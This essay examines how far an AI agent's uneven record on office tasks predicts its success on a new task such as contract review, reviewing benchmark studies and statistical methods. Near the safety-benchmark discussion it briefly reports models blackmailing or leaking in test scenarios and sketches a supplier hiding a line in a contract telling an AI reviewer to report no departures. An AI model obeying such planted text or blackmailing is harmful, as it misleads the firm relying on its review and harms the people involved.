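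*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives another example. Three friends start a football match in different positions and then swap places, and the model has to work out where one of them ends up. Llama-2 70B answered one such question correctly and failed on another with nearly the same wording. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the general pattern as "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, with similar prompts falling on either side of the boundary between them.

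A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because the model might have got the same question wrong on another attempt. Suppose a change to a task lowers an agent's chance of success from 90% to 70%. With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, so a 20-point drop would be only just distinguishable from chance variation.

A real drop in performance on new versions of test questions may also occur simply because the agent had remembered the originals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) recommends testing with rephrased and similar-but-distinct questions to guard against developers who train on material close to the test.

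The firm could run this kind of test on invoices, which are easy to check. It might take 30 old invoices and change only the currency, but it would need to rerun the originals too. If it ran only altered versions of invoices the agent had got right before, some would fail because no agent succeeds every time, and the firm would wrongly attribute those failures to the new currency.

### Why resemblance misleads people

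The football questions come from a larger study of how people generalise. Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. When people did revise, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn, with an AUROC of 0.81. They reacted more to errors than to successes, and the predicted chance that someone would revise averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. They also considered how hard the questions seemed. Success on an easy question did little to raise their confidence in a hard one, but failure on the easy question lowered it. This is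 a reasonable way to judge a person, but it can fail for a model. Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. A model scores higher when people are confident about the answers it gets right and doubtful about the ones it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more when a user demands more confidence before relying on the model. GPT-4 matched human expectations best of the eight for a user who demands 50% confidence, scoring 0.569, but worst for one who demands 99%, scoring 0.379.

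The second result has attracted interest, but its ranking of the models is weak evidence that a more capable model can be more dangerous to rely on. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold, and Vafa and colleagues used a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The models are also old, and they answered short questions instead of acting over many steps.

The argument behind the result holds regardless. If a model can do only arithmetic, a user who notices this will give it only arithmetic and get correct answers every time. A better model might do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. If the same user saw it solve a hard calculus problem, she might conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she then gave it equal amounts of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers would be wrong. The better model is at least as good on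 every question, but she would get worse results because its successes led her to give it problems it can't solve.

The firm's manager is in a similar position. The manager would never have considered an agent for contracts if it had failed half its invoices. This agent is being considered because it did well on other tasks, but nobody has checked whether performance on those tasks is good evidence of performance on contracts.

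### Where the unevenness might come from

Knowing why agents have weak spots would help the firm judge whether contracts are likely to be one. Researchers have proposed several causes, but the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

The simplest explanation is training data. Metz points out that models learn from the internet, which records a lot of what people do on computers but relatively little about the physical world. The poor results of household robots fit this explanation, as do the results of *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks on which the three strongest agents succeeded in 38% of attempts at moving objects and only 11% of attempts at using tools. But physical tasks also require vision and fine control, so agents may fail at them for reasons other than a lack of training data. Contracts are text, which would seem to favour the agent, though its training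 data is unlikely to include the firm's own standard terms.

Another explanation is the heavy training on automatically graded tasks that Kwa described. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "jagged intelligence", has argued that models "spike" in ability near such tasks, an argument Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote. Recent progress supports him, since mathematics and programming are easy to grade and models have improved at them very fast. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with employment in the United States economy and found that the benchmarks also favour work that is easy to verify, and concentrate overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics. That makes Karpathy's claim harder to test, because benchmarks rarely cover the kinds of work that companies train models on least.

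Ease of grading can't fully explain why agents do better on some tasks than others. Clock reading is very easy to grade, yet models still did badly at it. Every task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* has a pass or fail grade, but success rates differed by 34 points between domains. A company that could train on a task may also choose not to. Morris and colleagues say that training on verifiable tasks may increase jaggedness, and they suggest testing this by measuring the index at different stages of training.

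Perception and tools are an easier explanation to test, because one can change the scaffold and keep the model. On *Embodied First Exam*, a new scaffold changed a model's success rate by up to 12 points. The effect was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Metz reported in April 2026 that the leading systems had failed to master any of them. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's own features for managing context, a 37-point difference due to the scaffold alone.

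Whether a failure comes from the scaffold or the model matters to the firm, because it can fix a scaffold but can't retrain a model. If half its supplier contracts are scanned images, the agent may fail on those because it misreads the page, not because it misunderstands the law. The firm could find out with little effort by running a few contracts in both scanned and typed form.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes a deeper cause: models lack some of the abilities that keep human performance consistent, above all metacognition, which means monitoring one's own work and correcting course. A student who gets a D can double her efforts, and a person who is worse than a machine at every step of a job may still finish it by noticing mistakes before they pile up. The paper presumes, but doesn't claim to have shown, that the lack of these abilities underlies uneven performance. In the Princeton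 tests, agents' stated confidence was only weakly linked to their actual success, which is consistent with the idea.

All these explanations are hard to separate in large models, because nobody knows which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) therefore studies small networks on an artificial task with two known layers. The lower layer adds up numbers from a board of records. The upper layer uses one of those sums and a setting carried over from earlier boards to determine the probabilities of what comes next. Researchers train a network on the upper layer only, then examine how much of the lower layer it has learned and whether its errors match the parts it hasn't learned. This setup is less realistic, but it makes the cause of a failure visible.

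### Uneven people and smoother models

One reply is that people are uneven too. An excellent contract lawyer may be very bad with spreadsheets, but firms can still hire lawyers for legal work. Morris and colleagues allow for this in their definition of jaggedness. They compare a model's strengths and weaknesses with the average pattern across many people and define jaggedness as a departure from that pattern, so a model that is uneven in the same way as people counts as smooth.

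Employers cope with unevenness in people because they can roughly predict it, so the reply is right that unevenness alone isn't the problem. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) offers some support from laboratory experiments in which participants predicted the choices of other people and of AI systems. Participants projected their own preferences onto both to a similar degree, but they predicted people's choices substantially more accurately. The experiments tested choices, not skill at work, so they are only an analogy. Still, imagining how she would handle a contract herself helps a manager predict a new colleague's work better than an agent's.

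The other reply is that the gaps are closing, and plenty of evidence from particular tests supports it. Agents' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to a majority of the points within six months. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of the benchmark's office tasks in March 2024 and 98% in June 2026. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. The two completion rates aren't strictly comparable, because Styles and Miller improved the benchmark in between, but the corrections are unlikely to explain such a large gain.

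High overall success also limits how much an agent's performance can vary between the types of task it was measured on. If an agent succeeds on 180 of 200 tasks, and 40 of the 200 are of one type, all 20 failures could be of that type, which would put its success rate on that type at 50%. At 98% overall it would have only four failures, so it would have succeeded on at least 36 of those 40. A firm whose agent reaches 98% on a broad mix of work therefore has much less reason to worry about weak spots within that mix.

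The limit doesn't extend to work outside the mix, such as contracts. Progress is also uneven. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists findings that larger models can do worse on certain benchmarks and that more reasoning steps can lower accuracy. Styles and Miller found that whole classes of error had disappeared, but the best models still made some basic mistakes, a few of which caused irreversible harm. Morris and colleagues expect this unevenness to last, but they concede that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could find and fix its own weak spots.

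## Whether success on one kind of task goes with success on another

An uneven agent can still be good at most things, and models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. If the same is true of office work, the agent's 180 successes on five types of task should be some evidence that it will do well on a sixth. But this pattern comes from comparing many models, and the firm has only one agent, so the pattern may not show how reliable that agent will be on a new type of task.

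### A general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, contributed to performance on every test, alongside abilities specific to each one. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a version of this idea for AI models. A model's result on a test item is

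x = λg + ε

where g is the model's level on the general factor, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the item depends on that factor, and ε is everything else. The paper contrasts this with a model in which every benchmark has its own factor, uncorrelated with all the rest. If the general-factor model were right, results on invoices would be evidence about contracts as long as both depend heavily on g. If the other were right, they would be no evidence at all.

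Real scores fall in between. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to find such factors. One research team fitted three factors to the scores of 29 language models. The largest, which they called comprehension, accounted for 33% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and it correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. The fit fell short of the usual standard in social science, which the team attributed to the small sample. The review also reports an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tasks, and a two-factor model that fit acceptably. At that correlation, scores on one task account for about 31% of the variation in scores on the other (0.56²), so abilities overlap a good deal, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

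### One number for each model

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

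Each model gets only one number, so the quality of the fit shows how much of its performance one number can capture. R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula reproduces, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These values can still leave large errors. If models' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.71 would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The team also calculated both R² averages from the scores it had used to estimate the numbers, and fitting those scores is easier than predicting new ones.

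Ho and colleagues ran a harder check with METR's results on software tasks. For each model, METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The team fitted the relation between capability and the logarithm of that length on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. Single benchmarks predicted less well, with a median R² of 0.62. So a broad record seems to predict better than a narrow one, which is a point in favour of the firm's five types of task over 200 invoices.

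The single number misses some systematic differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different things. They also report that Epoch's analysis of benchmark scores found two components, general capability and a second one that Epoch nicknamed "Claudiness". If the firm's agent ran on a Claude model, its 37 bug fixes might be better evidence of its coding ability than of its ability to read scanned contracts.

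### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

Suppose three agents have attempted two types of task.

| Agent | Success on type A | Success on type B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% |
| Second | 60% | 20% |
| Third | 80% | 30% |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, the highest possible value, even though the agent that succeeds on 80% of A succeeds on only 30% of B. A correlation measures whether agents that are above average on one type are also above average on the other. It does not depend on the averages, so halving every score on B would leave it at 1.

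Agents can also be reliable on two types of task even when their scores on the two are negatively correlated. Suppose three agents score 95%, 96% and 97% on one type and 97%, 95% and 96%, respectively, on the other. The correlation is −0.5, but each agent succeeds on at least 95% of both types, so a manager who refused to trust any of them because of the correlation would be making a mistake.

The correlation in the table is still useful to someone who has other agents' scores on B. In the table, success on B equals half of success on A, minus 10 percentage points, so a fourth agent that succeeded on 70% of A should succeed on about 25% of B. The firm can't make this kind of prediction from its own log, which covers only one agent and no contracts. It would need results from other agents that had reviewed similar contracts and faced a similar standard of acceptance.

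Scores on different tasks can rise together because newer and larger models tend to be better at many things at once. In the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Two skills can therefore improve together without either depending on the other, much as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. The correlation would still help predict an ordinary new model's performance on one skill from its performance on the other, but it would be misleading for a model whose developer had trained it heavily on one skill and hardly at all on the other.

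### Similar models and small samples

Correlations also depend on which models are in the comparison. Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across a wide range of models. Someone then looks only at a narrower group, whose scores on the first test have k times the original spread. If the relation between the tests and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

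r′ = rk / √(r²k² + 1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.8 between models' general scores and their performance on a particular job falls to 0.55 when the spread of general scores halves, and to 0.32 when it shrinks to a quarter. The leading models have similar general scores, so those scores are likely to be a poor guide for a firm choosing which of them is best at a particular job.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found even weaker correlations when they compared 12 models' published results on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their results on agent benchmarks for software repair, command-line work and customer service. Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative. But the models' general scores were bunched together, mainly between 80 and 90 on the knowledge and mathematics tests. Six models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,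 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Those negative correlations should also be read cautiously because they compare different versions of the models. The general scores came from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. The agent scores came from the finished versions, and the later training could have changed the models' ranking. Some scores were also missing. Rankings on the agent benchmarks were more similar to one another than to rankings on the general tests, at least at the top, where GLM-4.5, LongCat-Flash and Kimi-K2 did well on several of the agent benchmarks.

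Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared a wider range of finished models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3-mini. They combined each model's scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared the result with its success on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The rank correlation, which compares the models' order on two tests, was 0.60 across 20 models. Qin and colleagues also used MMLU and τ²-bench. The wider range of models probably explains part of the difference between the two findings, and the use of finished models may explain more of it.

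Correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless agent activity as harmless and avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with all 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when they left out one organisation's models at a time.

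### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence that scores on simple tests can predict how models do as agents. They took 14 recent models and 19 cheap benchmarks of short, self-contained questions. For each of four agent benchmarks, they searched for the 100 questions whose results best tracked the models' agent scores, then fitted a formula to predict the agent score from the answers to those questions. To test the predictions on data not used to build the predictor (a held-out test), they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

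| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The predictions cost less than 1% as much as running the full agent benchmarks, but a small prediction error doesn't mean that they rank the models well. On SWE-bench Verified, they had their smallest error but also their lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' scores are close together, so any guess near the average is nearly right. A standard statistical method used for comparison had an average error of only 2.8 points on that benchmark, even though it ranked the models little better than chance (a rank correlation of 0.15).

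The questions that best predict performance on a task don't have to resemble the task. For SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to write text patches, 63 of the 100 questions came from tests of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models most sharply. Cutting the number of questions from 100 to 25 made little difference, with an average error of 4.0 points and a rank correlation of 0.83. Both results suggest that the method relies heavily on the models' general strength, so it could fail for a model with unusual training, which Song and colleagues give as its main limitation.

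The study is small for a formula with 100 inputs, all four agent benchmarks used the same scaffold, and three of the four concern software. It also tested its predictions only on held-out models, never on a held-out type of task. To predict one model's score on GAIA, the method could use 13 other models' GAIA scores. The firm has a different problem because it has plenty of results for its agent but none for contracts.

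### Closer matches

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much it helps when a test resembles the work. It tested 22 models (several counted twice, with extended reasoning on and off) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on images and video, with 200 in each of five areas: web and app use, first-person video, games, spatial planning and robotics. In one question, the model sees a phone screen and must choose what to tap next.

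The models' rankings on these questions had a correlation of 0.67 with their rankings on MMMU-Pro, a general test that includes images, 0.59 with GPQA and 0.44 with a chart-reading test. Across 12 models, rankings on the spatial planning questions had a correlation of 0.895 with rankings on the physical tasks in SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which models act in simulated environments. Rankings on questions from the other areas correlated less strongly with SpatialWorld.

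The correlation of 0.895 is probably higher than those for the general tests, but the size of the gap is hard to measure. With only 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.895 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.97. The team also ran only 150 to 250 questions from each general test, which adds noise that would tend to lower those correlations. The lower agreement in the other areas is better evidence that a close match helps, because it involves the same 12 models and the same question format.

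Gupta and colleagues conclude that skill as an agent is a collection of separate abilities, not one general ability, but their scores suggest that the abilities are only partly separate. Across all 22 entries, scores on spatial planning have a correlation of 0.88 with scores on games and 0.60 with scores on web use, so models that are good in one area tend to be good in another. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on web use, Qwen3.7 Flash on first-person video and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the other three areas. With 200 questions per area, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain some of the differences in which model came first. But turning off GPT-5.6 Sol's extended reasoning lowered its score by 31 points on web use and only 10 on first-person video, a gap too large to be due to chance.

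Wang and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks presented as measures of agent safety were only weakly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.22 across 18 models. In one benchmark, a model judges records of what other agents did. Another tests whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data, and a third tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that these are different behaviours, so the scores needn't correlate. Scores on the harmful-task benchmark did correlate with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests, at 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge.

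Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at the retail tasks, but they did not tend to behave more safely. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. This matters to the firm if suppliers write the contracts, because a supplier could include a line telling any AI reviewer to report no departures from the standard terms. The agent's 180 successes on honest paperwork are little evidence that it would ignore such a line.

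### What these results can predict

The studies differ in how well they support predictions of an agent's success rate, its rank among other agents and its result on a single task.

| Evidence | Success rate | Rank among agents | Single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-number model of Ho and colleagues | Roughly, once other models have scores on the benchmark | Yes, less reliably among similar models | No |
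| Song and colleagues | Yes, for a new model on a familiar benchmark | Yes, for most pairs | No |
| Qin and colleagues | No | Hardly at all from general tests of strong models | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Well from a close match, moderately from general tests | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Poorly between different kinds of safety test | No |

The last column is the same in every row because all these studies relate average scores to one another, and the lawyer can't use that to decide which contracts to reread.

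The evidence best supports using track records to predict how agents will rank on a new kind of task. If the firm were choosing between two agents for contract work and one had a much stronger record across many kinds of task, it would be reasonable to try that one first. If the two records were close, a small test on contract clauses would be more informative than another general benchmark.

To hand over contract review, the firm needs to know the agent's likely success rate, and it doesn't yet have the data to estimate that from the agent's record on office tasks. If there were published results for ten other agents on both kinds of task, the manager could compare her agent with them and make a rough estimate. Without such results, even a strong general factor would let her predict only how the agent is likely to rank among other agents.

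## Calculating what a mixed record says about a new task type

The manager has no results from other agents, so she has to work from her own log. If the agent will do the same five types of task in new proportions, she can calculate its new success rate with simple arithmetic. Predicting its success rate on contract review requires stronger assumptions, because she has to decide whether contract review is similar to the office tasks in the log or too different for the log to help.

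### A new mix of familiar tasks

Suppose an agent gets 2% of one type of task wrong and 30% of another. If the easier type makes up 80% of its work, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. If the easier type shrinks to 30% of the work, the same agent's error rate rises to 21.6%.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what this means for organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. A benchmark has one mix of tasks and each organisation has its own. Gans shows that the loss in use exceeds the loss on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. If loss is simply the error rate, the difference between the two is

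Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ)eᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on type i, bᵢ is that type's share of the benchmark and wᵢ is its share of the organisation's work. In the example, the easier type loses 50 points of share and the harder type gains them, so the difference is −0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30%, or 14 percentage points.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect the difference to disadvantage the user. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who measures each span once gets an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

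In the formal model, tasks lie along a line and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. It interpolates between neighboring known points, and its average squared error over each gap is proportional to the gap's length. A benchmark that tests every gap equally underestimates the error users experience, because more of their tasks fall in the long gaps. Users' average error is 1 + CV² times the benchmark's figure, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users' average error is twice the benchmark error. In that case, a firm that relies on the benchmark will mistakenly adopt the system whenever the benchmark error is between 50% and 100% of the error the firm can tolerate. Adding more known points shortens the gaps but doesn't change the factor of two.

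The factor of two depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. People may ask most often for what training data cover best, which would make the benchmark too pessimistic. The condition in the revised paper is more useful to a firm because it allows for the benchmark being either too pessimistic or too optimistic, and the firm can check it against its own work.

The firm's 90% success rate is an average over equal shares of the five task types. If 60% of next quarter's tasks are spreadsheets and the other four types make up 10% each, the expected success rate is 0.6 × 75% + 0.1 × (97.5% + 95% + 90% + 92.5%) = 82.5%. This calculation, called reweighting, gives each spreadsheet result in the log a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and every other result a weight of 0.5 (0.1/0.2).

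Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because most of the weight now falls on 40 spreadsheets. The standard error rises from 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points, about the same as for a random sample of 83 tasks from the new mix. If the manager doesn't know the future mix, she can still put the overall rate between about 75% and 97.5%, the rates for the worst and best types.

The weights also affect which fixes are worth paying for. Raising the success rate on spreadsheets from 75% to 90% would add 3 points to the overall rate under equal shares and 9 points under the new mix. Gans argues that organisations with better information about their own work will move towards targeted fixes like this one, whose value is hard to see from a public benchmark. He also wants AI providers to report performance by task category, so that customers can reweight the results themselves.

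*Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, gives two conditions for correcting a biased sample in this way. Every kind of case in the new population must also occur in the old one, and the rule that determines the right answer must be the same in both. Reweighting results to predict success also requires the agent's success rate within each type to stay the same. If next quarter's spreadsheets are year-end accounts with ten times as many rows, the 75% success rate may no longer hold, and reweighting by type won't reveal the change.

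Contracts fail the first condition because the log contains none. The weight on each past contract would be contracts' share of the new work divided by their share of the log, which is zero. However the manager weights the 200 results, she gets an average of success rates on other kinds of task.

### A sixth type from the same pool

She can still make a forecast if she treats contracts as one more draw from the pool of office work that the other five types came from. In the framework of Milletarì and Kundu, with types in place of tasks, each type has its own true success rate. These rates vary around an average with a variance of τ², and the observed rate for a type also varies by chance because the agent did only 40 tasks of it. If σ² is the average size of that chance variance and k is the number of types, then the variance of the overall average is

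(τ² + σ²)/k

More tasks per type make σ² smaller but don't change τ².

The result depends a great deal on what the manager wants to predict.

| What she wants to predict | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Success rate on more of the same five types, in equal shares | 85% to 93% |
| Average success rate over all types in the pool | 79% to 100% |
| Share of successes in 40 tasks of a sixth type | 63% to 100% |

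The interval in the top row comes from pooling all 200 results and applying Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions. It is reasonable for questions about the old work. The other two rows use the five success rates as the data. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation, s, is 8.8 percentage points, so the standard error of the average is s/√5, or 4.0 points. With only five values, a 95% interval for the average extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so its lower end is 79%.

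That interval is for an average, and contracts are a single type. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, make the same distinction for researchers who combine many studies: estimating the average effect is a different aim from describing how effects vary from study to study. An interval for the next type has to include that variation, so its half-width is

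2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) = 27 percentage points

The 1 under the root accounts for the new type's own distance from the average, and the 1/5 accounts for uncertainty about the average. The formula gives a range of 63% to 117%, so the interval is capped at 100%. The interval is crude because the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread of rates, which can't be right this close to 100%, but it is still a better guide to contracts than 85% to 93%.

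### Two hundred tasks that count as fifteen

Part of the spread between the five types is luck. To estimate how much the types really differ, the manager can subtract the variance expected by chance from the observed variance.

The standard deviation of the five rates is 0.088 as a proportion, so their observed variance is 0.088², or 0.0078. For a type with success rate p, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/40, which averages 0.0021 over the five types. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate for τ² of about 0.0057, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points between the true rates.

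She can then turn this spread into a starting opinion about contracts. Under the formula (s + a)/(n + a + b) from de Finetti's approach, where s is now a count of successes, the numbers a and b act like earlier successes and failures. The usual distribution for such an opinion, the beta distribution, has mean μ = a/(a + b) and variance μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). With a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.0057,

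a + b = 0.09/0.0057 − 1 ≈ 15

So the 200 logged tasks give her about as much evidence of the agent's reliability on contracts as a trial of 15 contract reviews, 13 or 14 of them acceptable. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 90% average itself lowers the equivalent number of reviews to about 11.

Unlike the earlier interval, this estimate doesn't go above 100%. It gives a 95% probability that the true success rate on contracts is between 71% and 99%, with about a 30% chance that it is above 95% and a 5% chance that it is below 75%. These figures are too confident because the calculation assumes that the average and the spread are known.

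### Why more invoices hardly help

Suppose the agent does another 600 tasks, and the average and the real spread between types stay the same. If all 600 are of the five old types, the lower end of the interval for 40 tasks of a new type rises from 63% to about 64%. If they are spread over 15 more types, with 40 tasks each, it rises to 71%. The firm has then seen 20 types, so it knows the spread much better and the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.09.

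More results from the old task types can even reduce the value of the log. If the firm collected thousands of results for each type and the five rates stayed the same, none of the spread could be luck. The variance between types would be the full 0.0078, and the log would count for as much as 10 to 11 contract reviews instead of 15.

A firm that wants its records to help predict how an agent will do on new types of task should try the agent on many small batches of different tasks that are easy to check. Splitting invoices into euro and dollar invoices wouldn't help, because both are too similar to the task type the firm already has records for.

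The figure of 15 also depends on a spread estimated from five values. If the true rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the observed rates runs from 5 to 25 percentage points. The log would count for more than 100 contract reviews at the lower end of that interval and less than one at the upper end.

The whole estimate of τ² comes from the spreadsheet results. The other four types range from 90% to 97.5%, which is less variation than chance alone would typically produce in samples of 40, so without spreadsheets the estimated variance between types would be zero. The manager would conclude that all types are alike and pool the results. If she had then used the other four types to forecast the spreadsheet score, her 95% interval would have started at 82%, and the agent's actual score of 75% would have fallen below it. If most of the ten spreadsheet failures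 came from a missing software component that the firm has since installed, this record no longer describes the current agent, whose success rates vary less between types.

Milletarì and Kundu report success rates for an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after additional training by reinforcement learning. They cover the five business scenarios of Thinkingbox (booking, car insurance, consulting, retail and banking support), each with about 100 tasks. The following results, from the same calculations on their figures, show how much the answer can vary for real agents.

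| | Firm's agent | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five types | 90% | 52% | 61% |
| Lowest and highest type | 75% and 97.5% | 46% and 64% | 55% and 68% |
| 95% interval for a sixth type | 63% to 100% | 29% to 74% | 45% to 77% |
| Tasks of the new type that the record is worth | 15 | about 60 | about 160 |

Each column is based on five types, yet the record's value differs by a factor of ten. One reason may be that the Thinkingbox scenarios are more alike than invoices and bug fixes, since one team built them all as business workflows. But with only five types, much of the difference between 60 and 160 could be due to chance.

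Their figures can also be used to test the method by leaving out each scenario in turn and forecasting it from the other four. In nine of the ten forecasts, the model's score fell inside the 95% interval. The exception was retail before the additional training, where the interval ended at 60% and the model scored 64%. One miss in ten is compatible with an interval that should miss one time in 20. But this is only mild support for the method, because the ten checks overlap heavily and a score can easily fall inside such wide intervals. After training, for example, the forecast for retail ranged from 44% to 74%.

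### When the firm chooses what to hand over

These calculations assume that contracts are drawn at random, but firms tend to hand over easy, checkable work first. So the five types may have higher success rates than the pool as a whole.

Milletarì and Kundu call independent draws "a modeling assumption" of their framework and warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model. Some of the firm's task types are related too. Unit tests and bug fixes are both programming, and invoices and spreadsheets are both bookkeeping. If the agent's success depends mainly on the broader field, the firm has at most three independent observations, and the multiplier in the interval rises from 2.78 to 4.30.

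Exchangeability doesn't strictly require a lottery, because it is a judgement about what the manager expects. A manager who had picked five types from a list of office jobs without thinking about the agent could reasonably make that judgement. This manager would find it harder to make, because she knows that the firm held contracts back and that even a lawyer finds them slow to check.

She could lower her forecast, perhaps centring it on 80% instead of 90%. She can't work out from the log how large the correction should be, but the order in which the firm handed over the five types might give her some idea. If the agent did worse on the types that staff were more nervous about, contracts should get a lower forecast. Five types would provide only weak evidence, but it would come from the firm's own experience of choosing which tasks to hand over.

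Selection can also make the 90% estimate too low. A firm may hand over the tedious jobs that its staff dislike, and those could be harder for an agent than the work people prefer to keep. So the objection shows that the interval from 63% to 100% leaves out a source of error, but not that 90% is too high. The interval is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the firm had chosen its task types without bias.

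### A type unlike any in the record

If the manager can't treat contracts as another draw from the pool, she needs some other link between the old work and the new. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study the closely related problem of when a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user.

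They call the old data the source, S, and the new data the target, T. A rule h sorts each case into one of two classes, and H is the set of rules under consideration. Leaving aside sampling error, they prove that for every rule in H,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ

The term d measures how much the source and target data differ, based on how often the rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single rule in H achieves.

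Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent makes only yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a clause departs from the firm's standard terms. Its error rate on the old tasks is 10%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 20% on contracts, the firm would need ½d + λ to be no more than 10 percentage points.

The firm can estimate d without a lawyer, because the estimate doesn't depend on the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The worse the best classifier does, the smaller the divergence. But a very simple program could tell a supplier contract from an invoice or a bug report. If H includes rules that can do this, it can easily include two that agree on every old task and disagree on every contract. Then ½d is 1, and the bound is consistent with the agent getting every contract wrong.

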